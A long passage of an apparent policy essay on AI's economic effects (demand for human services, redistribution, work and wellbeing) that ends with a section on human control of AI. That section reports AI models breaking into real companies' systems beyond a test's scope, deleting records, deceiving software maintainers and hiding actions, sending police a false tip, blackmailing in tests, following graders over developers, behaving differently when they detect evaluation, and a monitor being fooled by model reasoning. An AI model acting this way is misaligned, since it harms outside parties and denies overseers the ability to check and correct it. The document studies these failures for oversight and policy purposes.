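Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, since care and education are far larger than the arts. He adds that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personal service. Trammell answers in a comment that the rich have spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages, yet society as a whole has become hundreds of times richer without spending much on human performers. This is a strong argument against predicting the future from the habits of the rich. It is weaker against Imas's claim about nurses and teachers, whose work has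 remained a large part of the economy, though mainly because machines could not do it.

### What buyers have paid

Imas acknowledges that nobody has the data to settle this. Researchers would have to ask customers, service by service, how much more they would pay to keep a person doing each task. The existing experiments mostly concern art and writing.

In one experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy instead of one of many, and 21% more for an AI-made print. Buyers seem to think anyone could always reproduce AI art. But a premium for owning the only copy can't support much employment, because it disappears when many people own a copy.

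Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to spending. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew it was by AI. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower but offered almost the same amount of money and work, even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing. The stakes were tiny and readers already wanted to know the ending, so the result may not apply to someone choosing a book in a shop.

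Evidence of demand for human work is stronger in music. *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that compared human-made and AI-generated songs and told only some listeners which was which. On average, listeners liked the AI songs better, but those who knew a song came from AI were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect, and in a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower ratings.

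Real market data are less encouraging. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam of a large online image marketplace that began accepting AI images in December 2022, provided that sellers labeled them. Goldberg and Lam compared the parts of the site that allowed AI images with those that did not. Total sales rose by 39%, but purchases of human-made images fell, and the number of artists working without AI dropped by an additional 23%. Buyers knew which images were AI-generated and bought them anyway. Many wanted a picture for a blog post or a pamphlet, so they had little reason to care who had made it.

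These studies show a preference for human work, but its strength varies widely by product. None of them tested what people would pay for a human nurse or teacher if a machine were equally good, and Imas's case depends mostly on jobs like those.

### How much people would have to spend

Suppose people spend a fraction *f* of national income on human-provided services, all of that money goes to workers, and machines do everything else. The labor share is then *f*. If a fraction *e* of adults have jobs, the average worker earns *f*/*e* times national income per adult.

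In the United States, the labor share is about 60% and 59.3% of adults work, so the average worker earns roughly the average income per adult. *f* would have to be about 60% to keep both employment and relative pay where they are. With a smaller *f*, the same number of workers could still earn as much as they do today if the economy grew.

| Average income per adult compared with today | *f* needed to keep today's average pay | Average pay compared with average income per adult |
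|---|---|---|
| Same | 60% | 100% |
| Twice as high | 30% | 50% |
| Five times as high | 12% | 20% |
| Ten times as high | 6% | 10% |

Whether 6% would be enough depends on what "decently paid" means. In an economy ten times as rich, 6% would give workers today's purchasing power, unless richer people outbid them for scarce goods such as housing. For workers to earn half the average income, *f* would have to be about 30%, however rich the economy became.

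Even 6% is more than ten times what the arts, entertainment and recreation sector pays in wages today as a share of GDP. Imas's broader categories employ nearly 50 million Americans, only about 18% of adults, so employing most adults would take nearly three times as many jobs. Many of the existing jobs would also fail the haircut test, because customers currently have no machine to choose instead. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Tawil quotes, doubts that there would be enough demand "to provide employment for everyone who wants it."

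Spending on human-provided services would also have to be higher than *f*, since some of it pays for buildings, equipment and profits. In arts, entertainment and recreation, wages make up at most about 55% of the sector's contribution to GDP. At that ratio, people would have to spend at least 55% of national income on these services for workers to receive 30%. If another 40% went to data centers and other investment, only 5% would be left for everything that machines make.

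### Growing used to AI

People may care less about having a human provider once they have spent time with AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to text with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger in the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Even some people who had originally asked for a human said they would choose AI after talking to one.

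In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). Preferences hardly changed among people whose assigned topics were not personal, which suggests that the personal conversations caused the shift.

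After a month, three-quarters of participants still wanted to talk to people. The study recorded what they said they would do rather than what they did, and their average age was about 40, so it doesn't show how children who grow up with AI companions will feel. But it does show that adults' preferences can change within weeks, so today's preferences are an unreliable basis for predicting employment decades from now.

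### Stars and imitations

Demand for human work could also be large but create few jobs. One singer can entertain millions through recordings, and much of the money may go to whoever has the highest status. If *f* were 30% but stars received two-thirds of it, all other workers would share 10% of national income. This is less of a problem in care, because one nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. The argument for mass employment therefore depends much more on personal services than on art or sport.

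Customers can act on a preference for human work only if they know whether a person did it. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half AI imitations. Participants generally couldn't tell which images were AI imitations, even when they felt sure they could. Someone who sells AI work as human can therefore charge the premium without employing anyone.

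Labels would help, and Friedrichsen and colleagues favor more openness about AI use. They note that under the EU's AI Act, a song with AI-written lyrics doesn't need a label if a person keeps final oversight. Labels may also hurt artists who use AI only as an aid, since *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down their work too. Imitation is harder in person, at least until robots can pass for people. But Korinek calls a doctor who merely reads out an AI's advice a "human veneer", and patients who discover this may decide they don't need the doctor.

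### Who buys the services

Workers can't support themselves just by selling services to one another, because they also buy machine-made goods, and that money goes to the owners of the machines. It returns to workers only if the owners buy human services. Suppose workers spend half their wages on human services and owners spend a tenth of their income on them. If *W* is workers' share of national income, then *W* = 0.5*W* + 0.1(1 − *W*), which gives about 17%. For workers to receive 30%, owners would have to spend about 21% of their income on human services. If owners spent nothing on human services, workers' share would fall to zero.

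Imas expects rich owners to keep buying, because people who want what others can't have are never fully satisfied. Trammell replies that they can also compete for status by owning rocket companies or by being the richest, neither of which requires human workers once machines can build machines. Spreading income from capital or transfers more widely would make demand depend less on the tastes of a few owners.

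## Income when wages are a small share of the economy

The abundance argument is that if AI multiplies output, a modest share of the gain could keep everyone well off even if few people have jobs. Suppose US output doubled from $33.5 trillion a year to $67 trillion and wages disappeared. The government could give each of the country's roughly 276 million people aged 16 and over about $60,000 a year by paying out a quarter of that output. If output grew tenfold, 5% of it would fund the same payment.

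This argument is about living standards, not about whether people will have jobs or a say in how AI develops. It has four premises: output rises enough, governments can tax the gain, they choose to share it, and the sharing lasts. More capable AI makes the first premise more plausible but weakens the case that bottlenecks will protect jobs. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) argues that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor, the central challenge will be sharing the gains, not producing growth.

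### How large the gain could be

In the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, GDP is $44.4 trillion and the labor share is 45.2%. Without AI, GDP would be about $33.5 trillion and the labor share 60%. Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion either way. Capital owners' income rises from $13.4 trillion to $24.3 trillion, so they receive nearly all of the gain of about $10.9 trillion. Divided equally among people aged 16 and over, the gain would be about $40,000 per person per year.

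No government could pay out that much, because owners need some of the money to replace worn-out chips and would stop investing if they kept nothing. The last column of the table uses a tax rate of 15%, roughly what the federal government might collect on such income under current law.

| Scenario for 2030 | Extra capital income | Per person aged 16 and over | Payment from a 15% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
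| Modest | $0.4 trillion | $1,500 | $230 |
| Substantial | $2.5 trillion | $9,200 | $1,400 |
| Extreme | $10.9 trillion | $40,000 | $5,900 |

The first premise therefore requires very powerful AI. In the substantial scenario, even the entire gain would not be enough for people to live on, although most would still have jobs.

Equal payments also wouldn't make up for individual losses. In the extreme scenario, office workers and other cognitive workers together lose about 31% of their income, or roughly $4 trillion. Capital owners could compensate them in full with a little over a third of their own gain, but nothing in the scenario makes them do so.

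### Taxing income from capital

The 15% rate comes from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, economists at Harvard and the Brookings Institution. They start from official estimates of the federal tax rate on new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs, which is about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings. Income from existing assets and unusually high profits is taxed at about 28%. They average these rates and allow for some evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income, so the government collects less from each dollar when income moves from wages to capital.

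In their most disruptive scenario, GDP after 30 years is 35% higher than without AI, but the entire gain goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population, and millions of people permanently lose their jobs. Federal debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to about 126%, compared with 175% without the extra growth. If the same gain went to both workers and capital owners in the richest fifth, debt would fall below today's level. When only capital owners gain, growth alone would not give the government a surplus to hand out, and Congress would have to raise taxes on capital.

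The simplest way is to raise existing rates on high incomes and corporate profits, and to end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains from before they inherited. But higher taxes on capital discourage investment, which slows the growth the abundance argument relies on. A tax on consumption avoids some of this problem because owners pay only when they spend. However, an owner who reinvests everything pays nothing, so the tax does little to prevent wealth from concentrating.

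If one country taxes data centers heavily, companies can also build the next ones abroad and sell the same service from there. Unless governments coordinate, the tax raises less money and slows growth more. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. A French insurer would then pay French tax on the AI it uses, even if the data center is in Texas. But the insurer could avoid the surcharge by running a free model on its own computers, and a tax on all AI use also discourages the useful kinds.

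Matt Bruenig, a columnist who writes about the welfare state, doubts that AI companies will capture most of the gain from AI. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he points out that in March 2026 customers could switch easily among 650 models on the service OpenRouter, and that some free models were at or near the level of the best. If competition keeps AI cheap, the gain will go to the firms that use AI and to their customers. A special tax on AI companies would then raise little revenue, but broad taxes on profits and consumption would still work.

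### Help with changing jobs

While most people still have work, governments can concentrate support on those who lose their jobs. American unemployment insurance typically pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The Americans in the August survey expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, so the payments would run out about two months too early. Longer payments would help, but they might also slow the search for work, since people tend to search harder as their benefits near an end.

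Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Until 2022, a federal program for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A new program with that formula and no cap would pay $15,000 a year to an analyst earning $80,000 who became an electrician earning $50,000. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that eligibility for the old program substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.

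But wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, or to a graduate who has never had one. Since AI's clearest effect so far has been on the hiring of young people, the program would miss many of those affected. Officials would also struggle to prove that AI, rather than a bad year for the firm, caused a particular layoff. Covering all laid-off workers would avoid this problem but cost more.

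Retraining has a mixed record in the United States, which spends less than a fifth of the rich-country average on training and employment services as a share of GDP. The programs with the best results screen applicants and prepare them for industries where local employers are hiring. Such programs can help a clerk move into a growing occupation, but only if one exists.

### Negative income tax and basic income

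A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. For example, it might guarantee $15,000 and take back 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings would receive $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 would receive $10,000, and the payments would stop once earnings reached $30,000.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 per person, slightly less than the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion a year, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. That is nearly half of the capital owners' gain in the extreme scenario and twice their gain in the substantial one. If a basic income replaced existing benefits, money would move from poor, elderly and disabled people to healthy adults without children, many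 with middle incomes.

The difference in cost between the two policies is smaller than it looks. If the government paid everyone $15,000 and taxed the first $30,000 of earnings at 50%, people would end up with the same money as under the negative income tax. The practical difference is timing. A basic income arrives every month whatever a person earns. A negative income tax requires officials to know what someone is earning now, so a newly laid-off worker might have to wait.

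Both policies can discourage people from working. Studies of other unconditional payments have found small to moderate effects, though most of those payments were small or made years ago. Discouraging work would matter much less in an economy with a permanent shortage of jobs.

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by how much each would protect people's agency and democratic power, how it would affect their welfare, how feasible it is, and whether it would hold up in different futures. Both are economists at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. A research paper with the same title covers 24 labor, welfare and tax measures. It uses an automated evaluation by multiple agents and considers futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. Its preferred strategy centers on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial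 policy, and introduces measures in phases.

The paper calls this a "least regret" strategy, one that should do reasonably well whatever happens. A negative income tax suits that aim because it costs little while most people earn a living and expands automatically if they stop. If nobody has any earnings, it becomes a basic income and costs as much as one. The automated evaluation is useful for comparing many policies on the same criteria, but it can't replace evidence from places that have tried them.

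### Owning the machines

A government could make everyone an owner of capital instead of taxing those who own it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the options by how much control they give people. With a basic income, citizens' only control comes from their votes and the government's power to tax and regulate. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote on how companies behave. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's supports public services. With universal basic capital, people own shares directly and receive dividends even if the company moves. Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens a switch to shut down particular machines, mainly to illustrate how far control could go.

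Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why public ownership might work better than a tax. Congress can cut a tax with a narrow majority, but selling the public's shares would meet more political and legal resistance. Companies also work hard to avoid taxes so that they have more money for shareholders, and under public ownership the public would be one of those shareholders. And people may regard a dividend as something they have earned.

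The main difficulty is the amount of capital required. At a return of 5%, a person needs $300,000 in shares to receive $15,000 a year. For 276 million people, that is about $83 trillion, nearly twice annual GDP even in the extreme scenario. A government that borrowed the money would be gambling that shares will earn more than the interest on its debt. It could instead require companies to pay a tax in shares. A government that waited to buy until investors had bid up share prices in expectation of AI profits would get a much smaller stake for the same money. Much of the wealth also builds up before a company goes public, and a fund that invested that early would have some embarrassing losses.

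Politicians could use a public fund of shares to reward their friends. People who own shares individually could sell them in a bad year and have nothing left for the next one, but a ban on selling would make the shares feel less like their own. Trammell and Ho note that people could also buy shares with a basic income if they wanted them. One reason they give for the state to provide shares anyway is that concentrated ownership could give a few people undue political power, which harms everyone else.

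Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations for the United States to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the company proposes wage insurance, training grants, and letting existing public investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment insurance. It reserves basic income and sovereign wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment, and is unsure which policies would be right in that case. Anthropic says it would help pay for these responses.

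This order makes sense for benefits that a government can raise quickly, but a fund takes years to build. A government that waited for mass unemployment would start buying shares late, when its tax revenue from wages was already falling. The unemployment rate can also understate job losses, so Anthropic recommends watching labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income as well. Average wages can mislead too. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), workers' total income can shrink near full automation because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

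### Whether governments would share the gain

Bruenig sees no need for new ideas to deal with AI's effects on income. Americans already move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and every rich country supports children, pensioners and others who don't work. He thinks ordinary taxes, universal benefits and more public ownership would be enough, and that higher productivity makes them easier to afford.

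He is right that the methods exist, but greater wealth has not made Americans keen to share more of it. Inflation-adjusted median income is over 50% higher than it was half a century ago, yet Dynan and colleagues find little public support for higher taxes. Congress has expanded health coverage for people on low incomes, but it also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and large benefit cuts in 2025.

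Public opinion also favors work over cash. In a Blue Rose Research poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. The gap was smaller in a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which machines do almost all paid work. In that survey, 39% preferred a guaranteed public job, 31% a monthly payment to every adult, and 6% no general help. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports tests of 79 policies on 56,000 people and warns that some policies large enough to address the problem will struggle to win support.

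Most of the people who gave these answers live in working households, and mass unemployment could quickly change their views. Whether governments would keep sharing income once workers had lost their economic leverage is a separate question about political power.

### Countries that own little AI

The American calculation assumes that the gain arises where the government can tax it. Korinek (2026) said in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, that distributing income is most difficult between countries. Korinek works at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, and gave his own views in the talk.

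Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year by answering calls for foreign companies, and those companies switch to AI. The country loses that income, while the savings and profits appear abroad. It could not recover the money by taxing AI use, because the companies using the AI are abroad. The country could still benefit from cheap AI doctors and teachers, and it could tax local firms that use AI. It could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, but a poor country has little money to invest, and it would have to buy the shares before its export income disappeared.

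For such countries, the abundance argument also depends on rich countries sharing the gain with people who can't vote in their elections. World output could rise enough to make everyone comfortable while whole countries became poorer.

### What work provides besides income

Even a generous payment might leave people worse off in other ways. In the survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought a future without traditional jobs for most people would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, compare this belief with research on people who already live without paid work or could afford to.

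Unemployment does serious harm. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher risk of death that year and still had an 11% higher risk twenty years later, although Denmark has a strong welfare state. Unemployed people are also much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, though their everyday mood may be about the same because they have more time for things they enjoy.

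Lost income explains only some of the harm of unemployment. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, a structured day and a shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not. A basic income would relieve the financial strain but would not make up for the other losses.

Retirement affects people very differently from unemployment. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70% of people when they retired, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and steadily improved for about 5%. However, early retirement seems to weaken memory and other mental abilities. The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire also fare worse, much like the unemployed.

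Social expectations seem to explain part of the difference. Germans who have been unemployed for a long time become much more satisfied when they reach retirement, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. People don't expect retirees to work. If most people stopped working, being without a job might carry less shame than it does now. If AI displaced only some people, the old expectations would probably survive and those people would suffer more. Most retirees have also had a career, so they are an imperfect guide to how a 25-year-old without work would feel.

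Many people want to work even when they don't need the money. In Swedish and American studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which is hardly enough to retire on at 40, but it was $7.2 million in one American study. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. A camp may offer unusually little else to do, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

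Other activities can provide some of what a job does. Older adults who volunteer even an hour or two a week tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, though healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer. Governments could also create jobs. In the 1930s, two American programs each employed roughly 3 million people, or about 6% of the labor force. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and the elderly would suit such a program today, because some of it requires little training or equipment and many families can't afford enough of it.

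The Gulf states have tried public employment on a much larger scale. In 2001, most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees, but they have had better pay and lighter work. Many young people stay unemployed while they wait for a government job, and these jobs became less common after oil prices crashed in 2014. A country that paid for public jobs by taxing AI companies could become just as dependent on a single source of revenue.

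Chan and colleagues also look at people who rely on a spouse's income. Their wellbeing depends mostly on whether they wanted the arrangement, but relying on a spouse can make it harder to leave a bad relationship. Someone who lives on a government payment is in a similar position. If the payment comes with unwelcome conditions, they have nowhere else to apply, while a worker with a bad employer can look for another.

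## Whether people can keep AI systems under their direction

Taxing data centers, or giving citizens shares in them, only works if people still direct the AI systems running there. Optimists about control mostly accept that these systems will sometimes misbehave, but they expect people to notice in time and correct the problem. Doing so requires more than having someone in charge and a way to shut the system off.

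### Control on paper and in practice

Suppose an official has to review 400 AI decisions on disability benefits in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, but reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, so her review has little effect on the outcome. Her agency could measure that effect by adding known mistakes to her queue and counting how many she approves.

She would have more control if she approved fewer decisions. In the same day she could read 24 files picked at random. If the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, she will find about ten errors in a month of 20 working days, and about 24 if the error rate rises to 5%. She would probably notice the increase, and she could act on it if she had the authority to suspend the system. Random checks don't help a claimant whose file nobody reads, so claimants would still need a way to appeal to a person.

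An off switch can also become too expensive to use. Suppose a delivery company's AI agents plan every route and its human planners have left. The owner can switch the agents off at any time, but each day without them costs $5 million and the company has $20 million in cash. She will put up with almost any fault that costs less than bankruptcy. She could regain some control by employing a few planners who regularly practice working without the AI, but she would have to pay them even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a competitor without them could charge less.

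People can still withdraw a leading AI system at short notice. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. That decision would have been much harder if hospitals had depended on the models and had no replacement.

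Even an AI system that obeys every instruction can be hard to control if people don't understand its decisions. Suppose a pension fund's AI does what the trustees tell it and earns good returns, but they don't understand the reasons for its trades. They can tell it to stop, but they don't know when they should. If it takes a risk that pays off in nine years out of ten, they could mistake a run of good years for skill and not notice the risk until the fund loses money.

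### Training on human text and feedback

Two arguments for optimism about AI systems themselves predate agents that work alone for many hours at a time. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said he was optimistic partly because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. In 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* that developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

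Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up human norms along with facts. Developers then reward the answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the argument from training, a system trained this way should mostly do what people want, even in situations its training did not cover.

Monitoring data suggest that serious misbehavior is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. But a heavily used model could still get around restrictions up to 100,000 times in a billion outputs. The true rates may also be higher, because monitoring counts only the misbehavior it detects.

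The human writing that AI models learn from contains bad examples as well as good ones. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this behavior to internet text portraying AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

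The weakest premise is that good behavior in training will carry over to new situations. A model can score well in training either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other on invented documents saying that it rewarded honesty. They then gave the copies a coding task that could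 be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The documents also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly followed the grader's preferences over its developers', far more than the early version did. Training another model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

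These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product in use. The rise during training is more worrying, because companies are doing more and more of this kind of training. Safety training may not remove the habit, because it rewards good behavior, and a model that seeks reward will behave well whenever it expects a reward for doing so.

### Finding and fixing faults between releases

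Perhaps AI doesn't have to be trustworthy from the start. Developers can find a model's faults, correct them and release a better version, as aircraft makers do after accidents. This works if they find the faults before the faults cause a disaster, and if each correction also works outside testing.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic also studied three of the incidents by rerunning parts of them with altered evidence.

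| Model | What it did | What happened in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized this |
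| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on concluding that they were real | It usually carried on |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence against that belief and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It also didn't find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August.

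The misbehavior was limited, in that the models worked alone, kept to the exercises they had been given and did not try to hide what they had done. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, went worse. This time the testers had deliberately connected the model, Mythos 5, to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it tried to deceive the maintainers of a piece of software and hide what it had done (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

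Failures also occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around limits on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those in the hacking exercises and says they had minimal impact. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while performing made-up tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The public learned of it in October.

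In response to what it found, Anthropic strengthened its monitoring, isolated its test environments better and set stricter requirements for outside testers. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

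The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation. Anthropic never found a single root cause of the biased reasoning, although adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it.

A model that recognizes a test can also behave better in it than it would elsewhere. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in November that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test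 and submitted the code the user would want. Højmark and colleagues chose their transcripts to illustrate the behavior, so the transcripts don't show how common it is.

Correcting models between releases therefore works, but it takes months and the measure of its success is uncertain. Both problems get worse if models improve faster, as METR found they now do at Anthropic. A more capable version then replaces each one sooner.

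### Using AI to check AI

People cannot review everything AI agents do. After the incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 years of full-time work.

Using AI to check other AI systems is promising because the checker does not have to be as capable as the system it watches. Spotting that an agent has entered another company's database, for example, is much easier than breaking in. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents, and the newest ones, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably. Filters from a released model would have stopped the three main incidents, and those in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two.

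But one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor classified the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning, so it did not detect any real harm.

A second monitor adds less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of harmful actions. Both will miss only 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if the same arguments fool both. Developers can reduce the overlap by using different models and by having some monitors look only at what an agent did and ignore its explanation. People also have to read a sample of the cases the monitors clear, because otherwise nobody would discover the harmful actions that every monitor misses.

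### Customers, courts and prices

Companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because few customers want an agent that deletes their records. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the safer companies have been more successful. Uber gave up its program after a test car killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its California permits after a serious accident, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

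Market pressure penalizes harm to customers more effectively than harm to strangers. A robotaxi accident happens in public, and everyone knows whose car it was. But the victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly not Anthropic's customers, and some might never have found out whose software had broken in. The July disclosures did not noticeably hurt the company either. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that in September it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

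Courts can make companies pay for harm to strangers, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $500 million to remove a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. Spending the money would benefit society, because the expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often criticizes Amodei, reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the two agree liability is necessary but cannot ensure safety alone.

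Prices might discipline AI systems more directly. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, a firm gives an AI agent computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to raising its own score, for example by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and the score, so it diverts capacity until another unit would add as much to profit as to the score.

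In the model, people and AI are more productive together, so if AI agents divert a lot away from useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. This limits diversion, but partly at workers' expense.

The risk of a shared disaster weakens an agent's incentive to do useful work. When all agents engage in diversion, an economy-wide loss becomes more likely, and such a loss destroys profits but not the agent's score.

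As a simple example, suppose an agent has 100 units of capacity. Once it has diverted *b* units, diverting another adds 20/(10 + *b*) to its score.

| Situation | Value to the agent of another useful unit | Units diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 10 |
| Useful AI work becomes scarcer | 1.25 | 6 |
| There is a 40% chance of losing half of all profits | 0.80 | 15 |

In the full model, the two effects can lead to two stable outcomes, one where disaster is unlikely, so agents divert little, and another where it is likely, so they divert a lot. Firms may also build too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk that its agents add for everyone else. In the version with one industry, people would be better off if all firms built slightly less, but Pinter also constructs a case with two industries where the market builds too little in one of them.

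In the model, if all firms spend more on checking, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. Moving some money from new AI capacity to checking works better.

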